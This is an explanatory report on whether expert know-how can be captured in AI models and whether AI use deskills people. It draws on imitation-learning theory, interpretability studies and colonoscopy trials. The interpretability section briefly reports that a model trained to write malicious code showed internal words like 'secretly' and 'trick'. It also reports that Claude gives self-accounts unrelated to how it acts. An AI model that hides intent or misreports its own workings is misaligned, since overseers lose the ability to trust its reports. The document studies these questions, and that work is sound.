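But a mistake changes the next situation. The clone may then face something its teacher never recorded, where its error rate could be far higher. In the worst case, it gets every later decision wrong as well. An average error rate of 0.001 over 96 decisions allows a total chance of 0.096 of making the first mistake, and all of that chance could fall on the first decision of the day. The clone would then have a 0.096 chance of losing all 96 quarter-hours, which gives an expected cost of about 9.2 units, or two hours and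 eighteen minutes. In general:

$$J(\hat{\pi}) \le J(\pi^{*}) + eT^{2}$$

Here $J(\hat{\pi})$ is the clone's expected total cost, $J(\pi^{*})$ is the expert's, $e$ is the clone's average error rate in the expert's situations, and $T$ is the number of decisions. Doubling the length of the task quadruples the worst-case extra cost. Ross and Bagnell proved this bound in 2010, and some problems reach it. If the mistakes were spread evenly over the day, a clone that never recovers would still lose about 4.5 units, since its first mistake would come on average about halfway through.

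In most work, mistakes are easier to recover from. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell showed in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010) that the extra loss is at most $uTe$ if an expert who took over after any single mistake could limit the loss to $u$ units. If a mistake takes an hour to put right, $u$ is 4 and the extra loss is at most about 0.4 units, or six minutes a day. But here $e$ must be the clone's error rate in the situations its own actions lead to, including those that follow its mistakes, which are rare in records of good work.

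### Asking the expert about the clone's mistakes

Ross and colleagues proposed a method called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, to supply the missing examples. Engineers first train a clone on records of the expert doing the task. They then let the clone do the task and record every situation it reaches, including the bad ones. The expert says what she would have done in each situation. The engineers add her answers to the earlier records, train a new clone on everything, and repeat. On a crane, the operator might look at a moment when the clone had let the load swing too far and say how hard she would have pushed the trolley.

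After enough rounds, at least one of the clones falls short of the expert by an amount that grows with $T$ rather than $T^{2}$, provided its mistakes are recoverable and the model can fit the expert's answers well. The number of rounds needed grows roughly in proportion to the length of the task. In the researchers' tests, DAgger outperformed earlier methods at steering in a kart-racing game and at playing Super Mario Bros.

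In the DAgger experiments, a person supplied the right actions for the racing game, and a planning program supplied them for Super Mario. Where no such program exists, DAgger needs a human expert. This matters when a veteran retires, because the firm can keep her records but can't use them to find out how she would correct a mistake that a clone makes two years later. If she is staying for another six months, the firm may gain more by having her correct a clone's mistakes in a simulator than by recording more of her routine work.

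The operator's answers may also be less reliable than her actions. Crane operators gave poor general instructions. Choosing a force for one moment should be easier, but she has to do it without feeling the load respond.

Later theory suggests that plain cloning is sometimes less fragile than the $eT^{2}$ bound implies. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, studied clones trained with the logarithmic loss, which is also the usual loss for language models. It heavily penalises a model for assigning low probability to what the expert did. They assumed that the expert always does the same thing in the same situation, that one set of weights covers the whole task, and that the model can represent the expert exactly.

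Under those conditions, the chance that the clone departs from the expert at least once during a run falls as the number of recorded runs rises, and does not depend on the run length $T$. One departure can spoil at most the whole run, so the expected loss in performance grows in proportion to $T$. Foster and colleagues also proved that, without further assumptions, asking the expert for corrections during training cannot improve on this guarantee.

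Foster and colleagues checked the theory with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game. After they adjusted the scores for the length of the task, the clones did no worse on longer runs. But the experts were programs trained by reinforcement learning, and a person is much less consistent. Bratko's students said they had relied on how long a reading had been moving in one direction, so the same instrument readings could lead to different actions. For experts who act partly at random, Foster and colleagues found that the clone's loss in performance can still grow with $T^{2}$ in the worst case. They also accept that cloning is often unstable in practice and say that current theory is too coarse to explain why.

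Imitation can be harder still for machines that move continuously. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz et al., 2025) shows that a clone's errors in use can exceed its errors on the expert's records by a factor that grows exponentially with the length of the task. This can happen even when the system naturally settles down after a disturbance and both the expert and the clone act smoothly and predictably. The result concerns the hardest cases that meet these conditions, so many real machines will behave better.

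One solution is to use a more complicated model, such as one that plans a short sequence of movements at once. Another is to collect demonstrations from a wider range of situations, as Arentz did in 1994 by adding turbulence to the flight simulator. Someone has to plan these recordings while the expert is still working, because ordinary logs of a calm, competent shift will not include those situations.

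### Copying the wrong clue

A clone can also predict the expert's actions almost perfectly for the wrong reason. De Haan and colleagues called this causal confusion in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019) and explained it with an example from driving. Engineers train a model on video from the driver's seat of a car with a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. A driver usually brakes for several seconds, so the light is already on in most frames where she is braking, and it predicts braking better than anything on the road does.

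The model therefore learns to brake when the light is on. When the model is driving and a pedestrian steps out, the light is off because nobody has braked, so the model doesn't brake. If the engineers covered the dashboard in the video, the model would have to use the pedestrian instead and would drive better, despite having less information. Recording more drives with the dashboard visible would not help, because the light would predict braking just as well in the new recordings.

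De Haan and colleagues produced the effect in Atari games by printing the player's previous action on the screen, which made the clones play worse. To address this, they trained a model that could work from different combinations of clues. They then found out which combination to trust, either by letting the model play and checking the score or by asking the expert about situations where the combinations led to different actions. Both methods require information that the original recordings lack.

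This complicates Bratko's advice to include an operator's recent history. When he added the previous push to the pole-balancing records, a learning program found a simple strategy of continuing to push left while the pole rotates left, and right while it rotates right. But the previous push could mislead a clone in the same way as the brake light, because people usually repeat what they have just done. Bratko discarded moments at which nothing important had changed, which reduced 999 moments to about 100 and presumably made simple repetition a less useful guess. He could do this because he knew what mattered in balancing a pole, and that choice is harder for a skill that nobody can describe.

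### Recovery in surgery, households and language tasks

Recent imitation systems are much more capable, and some of the best are explicitly trained to recover from mistakes. In *SRT-H*, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained a surgical robot on recordings of people operating on pig gallbladders outside the body. One model generates a short instruction in words based on the scene, and another turns the instruction into movements. The instructions include corrections, such as moving an arm back after it has missed its target. The robot clipped and cut the duct and artery of all eight gallbladders it was tested on, a 17-step procedure, without human help. None of the eight had been used in training. The robot also coped when the researchers changed its starting position or dyed the tissue to alter its appearance.

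This is good evidence that a model can learn to recover from its own errors when its teachers have shown it how. It is weaker evidence of reliability, since a robot that failed one operation in ten would still complete eight in a row about 43 per cent of the time. The tissue also did not bleed or move with breathing, so the experiment did not test many of the emergencies that call for an experienced surgeon.

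Physical Intelligence, a robotics company, reported in November 2025 on a training method called Recap for tasks such as folding laundry, assembling boxes and making espresso. The robots started from human demonstrations. People then took control when a robot went wrong and showed it how to recover, much as in DAgger, and the robots also practised alone and learned from whether they had succeeded. By the company's own measurements, this more than doubled the rate at which the robots completed some of the hardest tasks and roughly halved their failures. These results suggest that demonstrations alone had left the robots with much still to learn. No person already had the know-how that the robots gained by practising alone, so that part does not count as captured know-how.

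Language models show a similar difference between copying and practice. In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (2025), Chu and colleagues trained a fairly small model to navigate by compass directions, then tested it with "left" and "right". The model scored about 81 per cent on the changed task before the main training began. Further training on correct solutions reduced its score to about 1 per cent, while reinforcement learning raised it to about 92 per cent. Copying was still useful at the start because it taught the model to answer in a form that the reinforcement learning program could score.

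The solutions in this experiment were not records of a skilled practitioner's work, and a larger model trained on more varied examples might have stayed more flexible. Still, the result suggests a risk for companies that fine-tune a model on thousands of decisions made under one set of rules. The model may come to agree more closely with its experts while getting worse at handling a change that any of them would manage easily.

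### How imitation does on the four tests

A model that imitates an expert can perform well, sometimes better than the expert. The pruned autopilots, the factory scheduler and the surgical robot all performed well on the tasks researchers gave them. For this to happen, the work must stay close to what the records cover, and the records must contain the clues the expert used. On long tasks, the model also needs examples of recovering from errors.

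Adapting to new conditions is harder. Clones handled turbulence, new routes and displaced robot arms when engineers had supplied goals or experts had demonstrated corrections. These results show that imitation can extend an expert's skill to nearby situations, but not that a clone will respond correctly when a factory changes its raw material or a hospital starts admitting a different kind of patient. After such a change, someone who understands the work would have to produce new examples.

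A successful clone need not work the way its teacher does. The student's pole-balancing clone kept the pole up in a different way, pushing much more often than the student did. Suc and Bratko's crane rules came closer to describing the operator's own strategy, but only after the researchers had looked for his goals separately and simplified the result. A good score alone is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned the expert's reasons.

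None of these studies tested whether a novice could learn a skill from a clone. The nearest evidence comes from *Learning and understanding human skill* (Urbančič, 2001), in which six people each learned to control the crane simulator alone for 200 attempts and then compared methods. In the next 50 attempts, two improved significantly. One cut his best time from about 76 seconds to 57 and credited a single number he had not known before. Another, who had not yet found a consistent method, was confused by the advice and did not improve.

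Urbančič repeated the experiment with a physical model of a crane and used simple diagrams to help people compare strategies. Two of the six people cut their times by 13.5 and 20 per cent, while one said he was too used to his own way to change. No group practised without advice, so some of the improvement may have come from the extra attempts. The results still suggest that a correct description of a skill helps a learner only at the right moment, which a teacher has to judge. A clone trained to operate a crane has no examples of that judgement, because its records contain the crane's movements and nothing about the learner.

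## Whether know-how in weights is harder to reach than know-how in heads

Nobody can read a model's weights or a crane operator's brain, so opacity counts against the model only if the operator is easier to learn from. The operator can talk, but that helped little with Bratko's crane operators. Psychologists have argued since the 1970s about how well people can explain their own judgements.

### Why experts leave things out

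Nisbett and Wilson argued in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977) that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgements. Someone asked for her mother's maiden name can give it at once but cannot say how she remembered it. People more readily explain why they like somebody or took a particular job, but Nisbett and Wilson thought this fluency was misleading. In their view, people cannot observe what caused such choices, so they name a plausible cause, and they are right when it happens to be the real one.

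In most of the experiments they reviewed, people's behaviour or bodily reactions changed while their reports did not. Zimbardo and colleagues, for example, gave volunteers painful electric shocks during a learning task and then asked them to repeat it, offering some a good reason and others a poor one. Volunteers with the poor reason learned faster the second time and reacted less to the shocks, as if they had persuaded themselves that the shocks were mild, but they did not report significantly less pain. Bem and McConnell had people write essays against their own opinions. Those who believed they had a free choice moved towards the view in the essay, then claimed to have held that view a week earlier.

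These experiments are very different from a nurse explaining which patient to see first. A practitioner who has seen the results of thousands of decisions may have a better theory of her own work than a volunteer has of an unfamiliar experiment. Still, the findings are a good reason not to assume that a confident explanation is accurate.

The psychologists Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon replied that accuracy depends on what the questioner asks and when. Someone who thinks aloud during a task can report what she is attending to, because she only has to put it into words. If she has to explain afterwards why she acted, she may guess, because she has forgotten the cause or never noticed it. *Preliminary Comments Designed to Suspend* (Hurlburt, 1990) treats this dispute as typical of the polarised positions on introspection. But both sides give reasons to distrust a list of "why" questions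 put to a retiring expert on her last day, and Ericsson and Simon's argument favours having her talk while she works.

Thinking aloud still misses whatever an expert does without attention, and long practice makes more of a skill automatic. According to *Using cognitive task analysis to capture expert knowledge and skills* (Yates, Feldon and Clark), experts omit about 70 per cent of their decisions when they describe a complex task. At that rate, an expert describing a procedure with 20 decisions would mention about six, and the trainee would have to discover the rest. This matters in surgery because training relies heavily on surgeons' own descriptions (Clark, Pugh and colleagues, 2012, *The Use of Cognitive Task Analysis to Improve Instructional Descriptions of Procedures*).

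The 70 per cent figure comes from the description of a course that teaches a remedy, and the true share must vary from task to task. Researchers usually measure omissions against a fuller list compiled by interviewing several experts. That list still leaves out anything that none of the experts could put into words.

### Interviewing for the missing steps

The remedy is cognitive task analysis, a family of interview methods for recovering the decisions that experts leave out. Clark and colleagues counted more than 100 versions in an overview, according to Global Cognition, a site about cognitive skills. In a typical version, the analyst reads the manuals and talks informally with people who do the job. She then takes an expert through a real case one decision at a time, asking what he noticed, what else he considered and what a beginner would have missed. Afterwards she combines several experts'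 accounts, checks the result with them and turns it into a checklist, diagram or course.

*Dissecting cardiac surgery* (2021) shows how much detail interviews with experts can produce. The researchers divided coronary bypass surgery into stages and identified 137 distinct cognitive processes by interviewing nine experts, including surgeons, anaesthetists and the perfusionists who run the heart-lung machine. They prompted the experts with video clips, which partly addresses Ericsson and Simon's worry about memory, because an expert can react to a scene instead of reconstructing it.

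The main drawback is that these analyses can take a long time and require many experts, as *Task analysis method for procedural training curriculum development* points out. The paper suggests that simpler methods may be enough for procedures with fixed, well-documented steps, such as placing a catheter in a large vein. The builders of expert systems had run into the same problem. A good analyst can get much more out of an expert than an ordinary conversation would, but the expert still has to put the answer into words.

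### Guidance inferred from experts' transcripts

Another approach is to infer experts' methods from what they did, without interviewing them. In *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, Cho, Funk, Gupta and Yang tried this with maths tutoring for American pupils in grades one to five. They used an existing collection of real tutoring conversations, each ending with a pupil's mistake. Each mistake was paired with a novice tutor's reply and the reply an expert teacher would have given.

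The collection's creators had also interviewed four expert tutors, using cognitive task analysis, and produced a three-step framework. In it, a tutor works out what kind of error the pupil made, chooses a strategy and identifies the intention behind it. Cho and colleagues used this framework as the experts' own stated guidance.

They then gave 320 conversations to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, and asked it to extract the expert teachers' thinking. It listed eight steps, such as acknowledging the pupil's effort, asking probing questions and encouraging another attempt. GPT-4o also wrote two other versions of the guidance, one without the conversations and one based on them but limited to three steps.

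The researchers recruited people with no experience of maths tutoring and assigned them at random to one of the four sets of guidance or to none. Everyone saw the same three example conversations and then replied to five pupils' mistakes. After the researchers excluded people who had ignored the instructions or failed an attention check, 456 remained.

GPT-4o scored each reply from 0 to 10 for usefulness and for caring. The gap below is the expert's average score on a conversation minus the novice's, so a smaller gap means the novice came closer to the expert.

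| Guidance given to novices | Novices | Gap to experts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99 | 0.843 |
| GPT-4o, without conversations | 85 | 0.482 |
| GPT-4o, from conversations, limited to three steps | 94 | 0.463 |
| Experts' own framework | 87 | 0.429 |
| GPT-4o, from conversations, free format | 91 | −0.088 |

Guidance from the conversations narrowed the gap between novices and experts by 0.517 points more than the experts' framework did. Guidance that GPT-4o produced without the conversations did no better than the experts' framework, so the model's general knowledge of teaching does not explain the gain. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the negative gap runs from −0.784 to 0.607, so the gap does not show that novices had caught up with experts.

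Most of the gain was in caring, where the two kinds of guidance differed by 0.818 points. The difference in usefulness was small enough to be due to chance. The second of GPT-4o's eight steps told novices to begin by acknowledging the pupil's effort, and about 60 per cent of the replies in that group opened with something like "Great job" or "Good try". A novice can write that without understanding the mistake. The experts' framework mentions encouragement too, but only as one of ten options under a broader step. The experts may have known that encouragement mattered, and the framework's layout may have lowered the scores.

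The scoring is least reliable for usefulness, where better evidence would matter most. When eight experienced tutors rated a sample of replies, the rank correlation between their scores and GPT-4o's was 0.79 for caring and 0.54 for usefulness. (A correlation of 1 would mean identical rankings.) A second model, Grok, gave similar results when it rescored the replies. But no pupil saw the replies, so nobody knows whether they would have helped a child learn.

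A further test raises doubts about how much the transcripts added. When GPT-4o wrote the replies itself, general tips from a college's tutor-training page worked about as well overall as the guidance from 320 conversations, but scored lower on usefulness. Cho and colleagues did not give those tips to novices. Results also depended on the quality of the model. Two newer Claude models largely reproduced the results for written replies, while guidance from an older, weaker one did worse than the experts' framework.

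The study is good evidence that experts' records contain useful advice missing from their own account. But GPT-4o inferred the rules from transcripts the researchers gave it, not from its own weights. A company that had trained a model on a veteran's records and then deleted the records could use this method only if it first had the model generate new examples.

### What grandmasters learned from a chess program

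Researchers at DeepMind came closer to getting know-how out of a network. Their chess program AlphaZero learned by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) found many patterns inside the program that corresponded to human chess concepts. That study could look only for concepts people already had, whereas *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) looked for ones they lacked.

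AlphaZero chooses a move by exploring how the game might continue. Schut and colleagues compared a continuation it preferred with a worse one and recorded the network's activations along both. Activations are the numbers a network computes for a particular input, whereas its weights are the same for every input. The researchers then looked for a pattern that was consistently stronger along the preferred continuation and involved as few activations as possible. Each pattern was a candidate concept, with no name or description in words.

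The preprint *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) describes two filters for candidate concepts. The researchers first trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated each concept, and kept the concept only if this helped the weaker version choose better moves in new positions. They then compared each remaining concept with patterns from human games and dropped it if those patterns could account for it. The preprint reports that the first filter removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates and the second removed 27.1 per cent of the rest, so about 17 or 18 of every 1,000 candidates would survive both.

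Four grandmasters then tried to learn some of the remaining concepts. They first solved positions on their own, then studied example positions with AlphaZero's solutions, then solved new positions that used the same concepts. All four improved. With so few players, ordinary practice may account for part of the improvement, and the result doesn't show whether they won more games afterward.

Grandmasters are also exceptionally good at learning from chess positions. They were given no verbal rules and had to work out each idea from examples, much as an apprentice does beside a master. Chess made this easier because the board shows everything relevant and AlphaZero can play out alternatives repeatedly, whereas a hospital cannot replay a night shift with a different patient seen first. The experiment shows that people can learn know-how from a network. But AlphaZero had taught itself, so the experiment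 does not show that people can recover a retired operator's skill from a model trained on her records.

### Reading a language model while it works

Researchers can connect a language model's activations to words, which makes some of its processing easier to interpret. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, developed a way of doing this at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. A language model works in layers, each of which updates a long list of numbers. The researchers measured how small changes in this list affected the words the model produced immediately or later, and averaged the effects over 1,000 pieces of text. They used the average to translate the numbers at any layer into a ranked list of words:

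$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the list of numbers at layer $\ell$, and $J_\ell$ is the averaged effect of that layer on the last one. "Norm" rescales the result, and $W_U$ is the model's table for scoring every word. "Softmax" turns the scores into shares that add up to 1. Words with high shares are the ones the numbers tend to make the model produce. The researchers call this tool the Jacobian lens.

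Researchers told Claude to copy a sentence about a painting while working out 3² − 2 without writing out the calculation. The lens showed "nine" and then "seven" in successive layers, although neither word appeared in the copied sentence. In a model trained to write malicious code, the lens showed words such as "secretly" and "trick". A hospital might use a similar tool to check whether a triage model had detected that a patient was frightened, even if its answer did not mention this.

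However, the patterns the lens picks out never accounted for more than 10 per cent of the variation in the model's activations, and much of the routine work took place outside them. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude a text with lines of roughly equal length and asked it to continue. Claude broke its own lines at about the right place, but no number for the line length appeared in the lens. When they asked how long a line was, numbers appeared and Claude correctly answered 46. They then altered the internal numbers so that counts in the forties became counts in the sixties. Claude now answered 65, but the change did not affect where it broke its lines.

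Claude's use of the line length closely resembles tacit knowledge in people. Claude acted on the length without putting it into a form it could report, and produced a reportable version only when the researchers asked. This also shows that a model can give a correct account of itself that plays no part in what it does. Nisbett and Wilson thought the same was often true of people's correct explanations.

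Models' reports sometimes depend on what is happening inside them. When the researchers inserted the pattern for a word such as "lightning" and asked Claude whether it detected an implanted thought, it named the right word in most trials. In another experiment, the researchers asked Claude to think of an item from a category, such as a sport, and name it. They divided the internal pattern for each item into a small part that the lens could pick out and a much larger remainder. When they replaced the small part with another item's, that item was among Claude's five most likely answers in 59 per cent of trials. Replacing the remainder had this effect in only 5 per cent, so Claude's reports depended mainly on the small part.

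A vivid self-description is even weaker evidence. When the researchers suppressed the patterns the lens picks out, Claude's descriptions of its own experience became flat and mechanical. Its descriptions of imaginary people did too, so the vividness did not depend on anything specific to Claude.

Anthropic was studying its own models, which is a reason for some caution. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an openly available model. The neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace*, questioned the researchers while the work was still changing. Gurnee and colleagues themselves list several limits. The basic lens can identify only concepts with a single-word label, it does not show how those concepts fit together, and some of its lists make no sense to a human reader. They also cannot predict which tasks will bypass the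 patterns the lens detects.

That last limit is serious for anyone who wants to recover a practitioner's know-how, because if heavily practised skills become automatic in models as they do in people, the lens may miss the part that the expert could not explain either. The lens also works only on models that produce words, and a crane clone produces forces. Researchers have found useful concepts in AlphaZero, which doesn't produce words, but they needed a good deal of filtering and some very strong chess players to make use of them.

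### Where each store is easier to use

Weights are much easier to copy than know-how in people's heads. A hospital group can install the same triage model in 40 hospitals in an afternoon, while training 40 experienced nurses takes years, and no two of them will work in exactly the same way. That variety is sometimes useful, because one of the nurses may notice a mistake that all 40 copies of the model make.

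A model can also answer thousands of questions overnight, including ones nobody thought to ask the expert before she retired. The expert has limited time and patience, but she can point out that someone is asking the wrong question, as the clinic receptionist did with the building plans. A model may do this too, if its training and the information it receives allow it.

The clearest advantage of weights is that they are easier to test on invented cases. If the hospital suspects that its model gives too much importance to a patient's age, it can take 5,000 sets of notes, change only the age and count how often the decision changes. A nurse who read the same notes twice would probably remember her first answer, so researchers have to compare different nurses or wait until she has forgotten. But the tests on the model cover only what the notes contain, whereas an examiner can use an actor to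 test whether a nurse notices that a patient is hiding his pain.

Models are easier to study at work than people in some ways and harder in others. Researchers can record every number a model computes, and change one to see what happens, which nobody can do with a human brain. But they can't interpret most of those numbers, whereas an observer can often learn just by watching a person's movements, as Ikuko Tanaka did beside the head baker.

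Asking an expert or a model to explain a decision doesn't reliably reveal how it was made. An interviewer can probably learn more from an expert, by showing them a video, pressing them on a gap and comparing their answer with a colleague's. The best way to check an explanation from either is to use it to predict new decisions. If a nurse says she sees breathless patients first, an observer can write down whom that rule would put first in the next 50 cases and count how often she chooses the same patient. The same test costs much less to run on a model, and it also works on explanations from a third party, such as GPT-4o's account of the expert tutors.

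When a decision does harm, investigators can rerun a model on the same notes if the hospital kept both the notes and that version of the model. A nurse's memory of the decision may have faded, or shifted to fit what happened to the patient. But her employer and professional body can hold her to account, and she could lose her licence. A model can't be penalised in this way, so the people who built, bought or relied on it have to answer for it, and each may blame the others. If the hospital rents the model from an outside company, it may have no access to the weights, and the company may have replaced that version before anyone investigates.

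## Whether practitioners lose the skill once a model does the work

A hospital that wants to check its triage model needs nurses who can still judge patients without it. This section is about what people can still do when the model is switched off. Deskilling in Braverman's sense is a different matter, because it can happen before anyone forgets anything.

Three different problems can look alike from outside. With the crane system that keeps loads from swinging, an operator who caught loads by hand for years may get worse at it, and a newcomer who has only ever used the system may never learn. An operator who can still catch a load may stop watching for swing because she expects the system to deal with it. If the system fails, the load swings in all three cases. But the veteran may need only some practice and the inattentive operator only a warning, while the newcomer has to learn the skill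 from the beginning.

### The Polish colonoscopy study

Most of the direct evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and removes them. A common measure of performance is the detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. AI tools can help by marking suspicious spots on the screen. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) cites a review of 44 randomised trials in which the detection rate was 44.7 per cent with such a tool and 36.7 per cent without.

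In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies that the same 19 doctors performed without AI before and after they started using an AI tool. Four Polish centres introduced the tool in late 2021, and it switched on or off automatically according to the date. The comparison covered the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The doctors had an average of almost 28 years' experience, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

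Their unaided detection rate fell from 28.4 per cent (226 of 795 examinations) to 22.4 per cent (145 of 648). The 95 per cent confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it.

A change in the patients is a more plausible explanation. Poland suspended its bowel screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the free time for people on their waiting lists. The number of examinations, including those with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. The later patients were slightly younger, and the researchers adjusted for age only by separating people under 60 from everyone else. Rosenbluth, in *¿La IA hace que los médicos se vuelvan peores?*, adds that busier doctors may have paid less attention to each examination. The study has no record of how long they spent looking, which Zhou considers an important gap.

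The detection rate in examinations with AI is also puzzling. It was 25.3 per cent, lower than the 28.4 per cent the same doctors had achieved without AI a few months earlier. An earlier trial had found that this tool raised detection by about a fifth, which would have taken their rate to about 34 per cent. Perhaps the tool did little in these centres, or the new patients had fewer adenomas, or the doctors had become worse even when using it. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors had become worse. They also suggest that some earlier trials exaggerated the benefit of AI because exposure to it had already made doctors worse at the unaided examinations used for comparison.

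The rate for the five women among the doctors fell from 37.5 to 22.4 per cent, while the rate for the 14 men fell from 25.2 to 22.4, a change small enough to be due to chance. It is hard to see why AI would affect women so much more. Unusually high rates tend to fall back towards the average, which Budzyń and colleagues say could explain the large falls at the centres that started with high rates.

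Even if the fall was real, the doctors may not have lost any skill. They still did nearly half of their examinations without AI, so they were unlikely to forget in three months what they had practised for decades. They may have searched less carefully instead. Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment in which people's eyes moved less during colonoscopy when AI was on, and another in which doctors reading mammograms detected less when they expected AI support. According to Centrum.cz's *Lékaři s AI přehlédli 22 % nádorových lézí*, Romańczyk said his team could not tell whether the doctors saw less or carried out the examination differently. The team also did not check whether the fall reversed.

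In a letter about the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argued that doctors may have shifted their attention to other parts of the work, such as exposing more of the bowel wall or deciding which growths matter. They call this skill reallocation and think it is harmful only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when AI is absent or wrong. This is plausible, but the study did not measure whether the doctors had improved at anything else. Budzyń, Romańczyk and Yuichi Mori replied that their study was meant to generate hypotheses.

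### Later results from Norway and Japan

Mori also worked on a Norwegian study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026). It covered 5,013 colonoscopies that 13 doctors performed before, during and after a period of using AI. The researchers counted examinations in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more. Such polyps are easier to record than adenomas because they do not require a laboratory test.

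| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven with 100 to 1,000 earlier colonoscopies | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six with more than 1,000 | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The experienced doctors hardly changed. The others found more polyps while the tool was on, but with adjustment for differences between patients, they did about as well afterwards as they had before. The researchers had expected the improvement to last. The tool seems to have helped these doctors without teaching them much or making them worse.

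The study cannot rule out a smaller loss, because the results for all 13 doctors together are compatible with anything from a fall of about four percentage points to a rise of about two. It also had no comparison group that never used AI. The less experienced doctors took about two years to complete the three phases, and what they learned in that time could have hidden some harm from the tool. Three of them did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

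Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, followed doctors for three years at a Japanese hospital where half the examination rooms had AI. They compared 2,356 patients examined with AI to the same number of similar patients examined without it. Unaided detection did not decline. Doctors who started with a detection rate of at least 25 per cent got better at working without AI, while the rest stayed about the same. The study had no control group of doctors who never used the tool, so the better doctors might have improved anyway. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on the study, welcomed the result but noted that the study took place at a single centre, excluded beginners and had developers of the AI system among its authors.

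A later letter, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), points out that doctors working without AI at the Japanese hospital found invasive cancer more than twice as often as those working with it, and also found more large adenomas. The letter suggests that the tool distracts doctors with trivial growths. If so, a doctor could keep her skill but use it less well whenever the tool is on, and the overall detection rate would not show this.

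*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study. Taken with the results from Norway and Japan, that study is weak evidence that experienced doctors lose their skill, but better evidence that hospitals should measure performance without AI, since figures for AI-assisted work would have missed something found in each of the three studies. *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) reports that a much larger American study, covering over 334,000 colonoscopies, found that AI raised detection among doctors at every skill level. But that result covers only work with AI available, so it doesn't show what the doctors could do without it.

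### People who are still learning

Beginners may be at greater risk than veterans, because they have no earlier skill to fall back on. Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues (2026), in *AI as Teammate*, use the term "never-skilling" for failing to acquire a skill one should have developed. They mention a junior doctor whose AI-written note was flawless but who struggled to explain the reasoning in it.

In January 2026 Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin published an experiment for Anthropic in which 52 software developers had to learn an unfamiliar software library (a collection of ready-made code) and then take a test of how well they understood it. Centrum.cz reports that developers who simply accepted AI-written code scored 17 percentage points lower than those who worked without AI. Centrum.cz's *Lékaři po používání AI přehlíželi o 20 % více nádorů* is less clear about which AI users the figure covers,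 so it may not apply only to those who passively accepted the code.

In both accounts, how people used AI mattered. Developers who asked follow-up questions or wanted explanations did better than those who handed the problem to the AI. This suggests that AI can help people learn, although developers who ask more questions may be better learners anyway. To separate these effects, researchers would have to randomly assign people to ask for explanations or accept finished code. The experiment measured understanding rather than how much people believed they had learned, but it does not show what happens over a career, when a developer uses many libraries and has to repair code that AI wrote.

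Tsim and colleagues also warn of "mis-skilling", in which a learner acquires a faulty skill and takes it for a real one. They cite a study in which medical students who saw misleading explanations written by AI diagnosed cases less accurately than they did with no explanation. The students' confidence also no longer matched whether they were right. This is good evidence that AI can mislead students while they are using it. It would be mis-skilling if they later repeated the mistakes on cases without AI.

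### The cancer specialists, and what people report about themselves

*From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (Ehsan, Passi and colleagues, 2026) reports a year-long study of cancer specialists' use of AI. At first the work became more efficient, while the specialists' expert judgement gradually dulled, an effect the researchers call "intuition rust". This later developed into loss of skill and a feeling among specialists that their professional identity had become a commodity. Ehsan and colleagues call the early harm asymptomatic because nobody notices it while the AI is working well.

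Studying one workplace for a year can reveal changes that a detection rate cannot, such as a specialist no longer forming her own opinion before looking at the AI's. But the study's published summary gives no test scores for specialists working without AI, so it is stronger evidence about how their work changed than about how many more mistakes they would make alone.

Surveys are even weaker evidence of skill loss. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) reports that 70 per cent of nurses and 77 per cent of physicians in an American survey worried about losing skills through over-reliance on AI. They may be right, but people often judge their own competence badly. In one study that Tsim and colleagues describe, at least 95 per cent of 157 first-year medical students who practised on simulated patients overestimated how well they had done. Doctors may also make the opposite mistake, feeling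 rusty when they perform as well as ever.

In *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026) surveyed between 21 and 36 students and staff at a German institute three times over six months, checking their answers as well as their confidence. In the last survey, accuracy fell from 95.2 per cent on the easiest mathematical problem to 47.8 per cent on the hardest, where people's belief that they were right exceeded their actual success by 34.6 points. The results suggest that people trust AI too much on hard problems. They cannot show that anybody's own ability declined, because the fall in accuracy is between problems in a single survey and participants could use ChatGPT throughout.

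### Who trains the next experts

A profession can lose know-how even if none of its members gets worse. *The AI Deskilling Paradox*, in Communications of the ACM, quotes Matt Beane, who studies work and technology, on one way this could happen: senior engineers can do more with AI, while juniors lose the benefit of working with those seniors.

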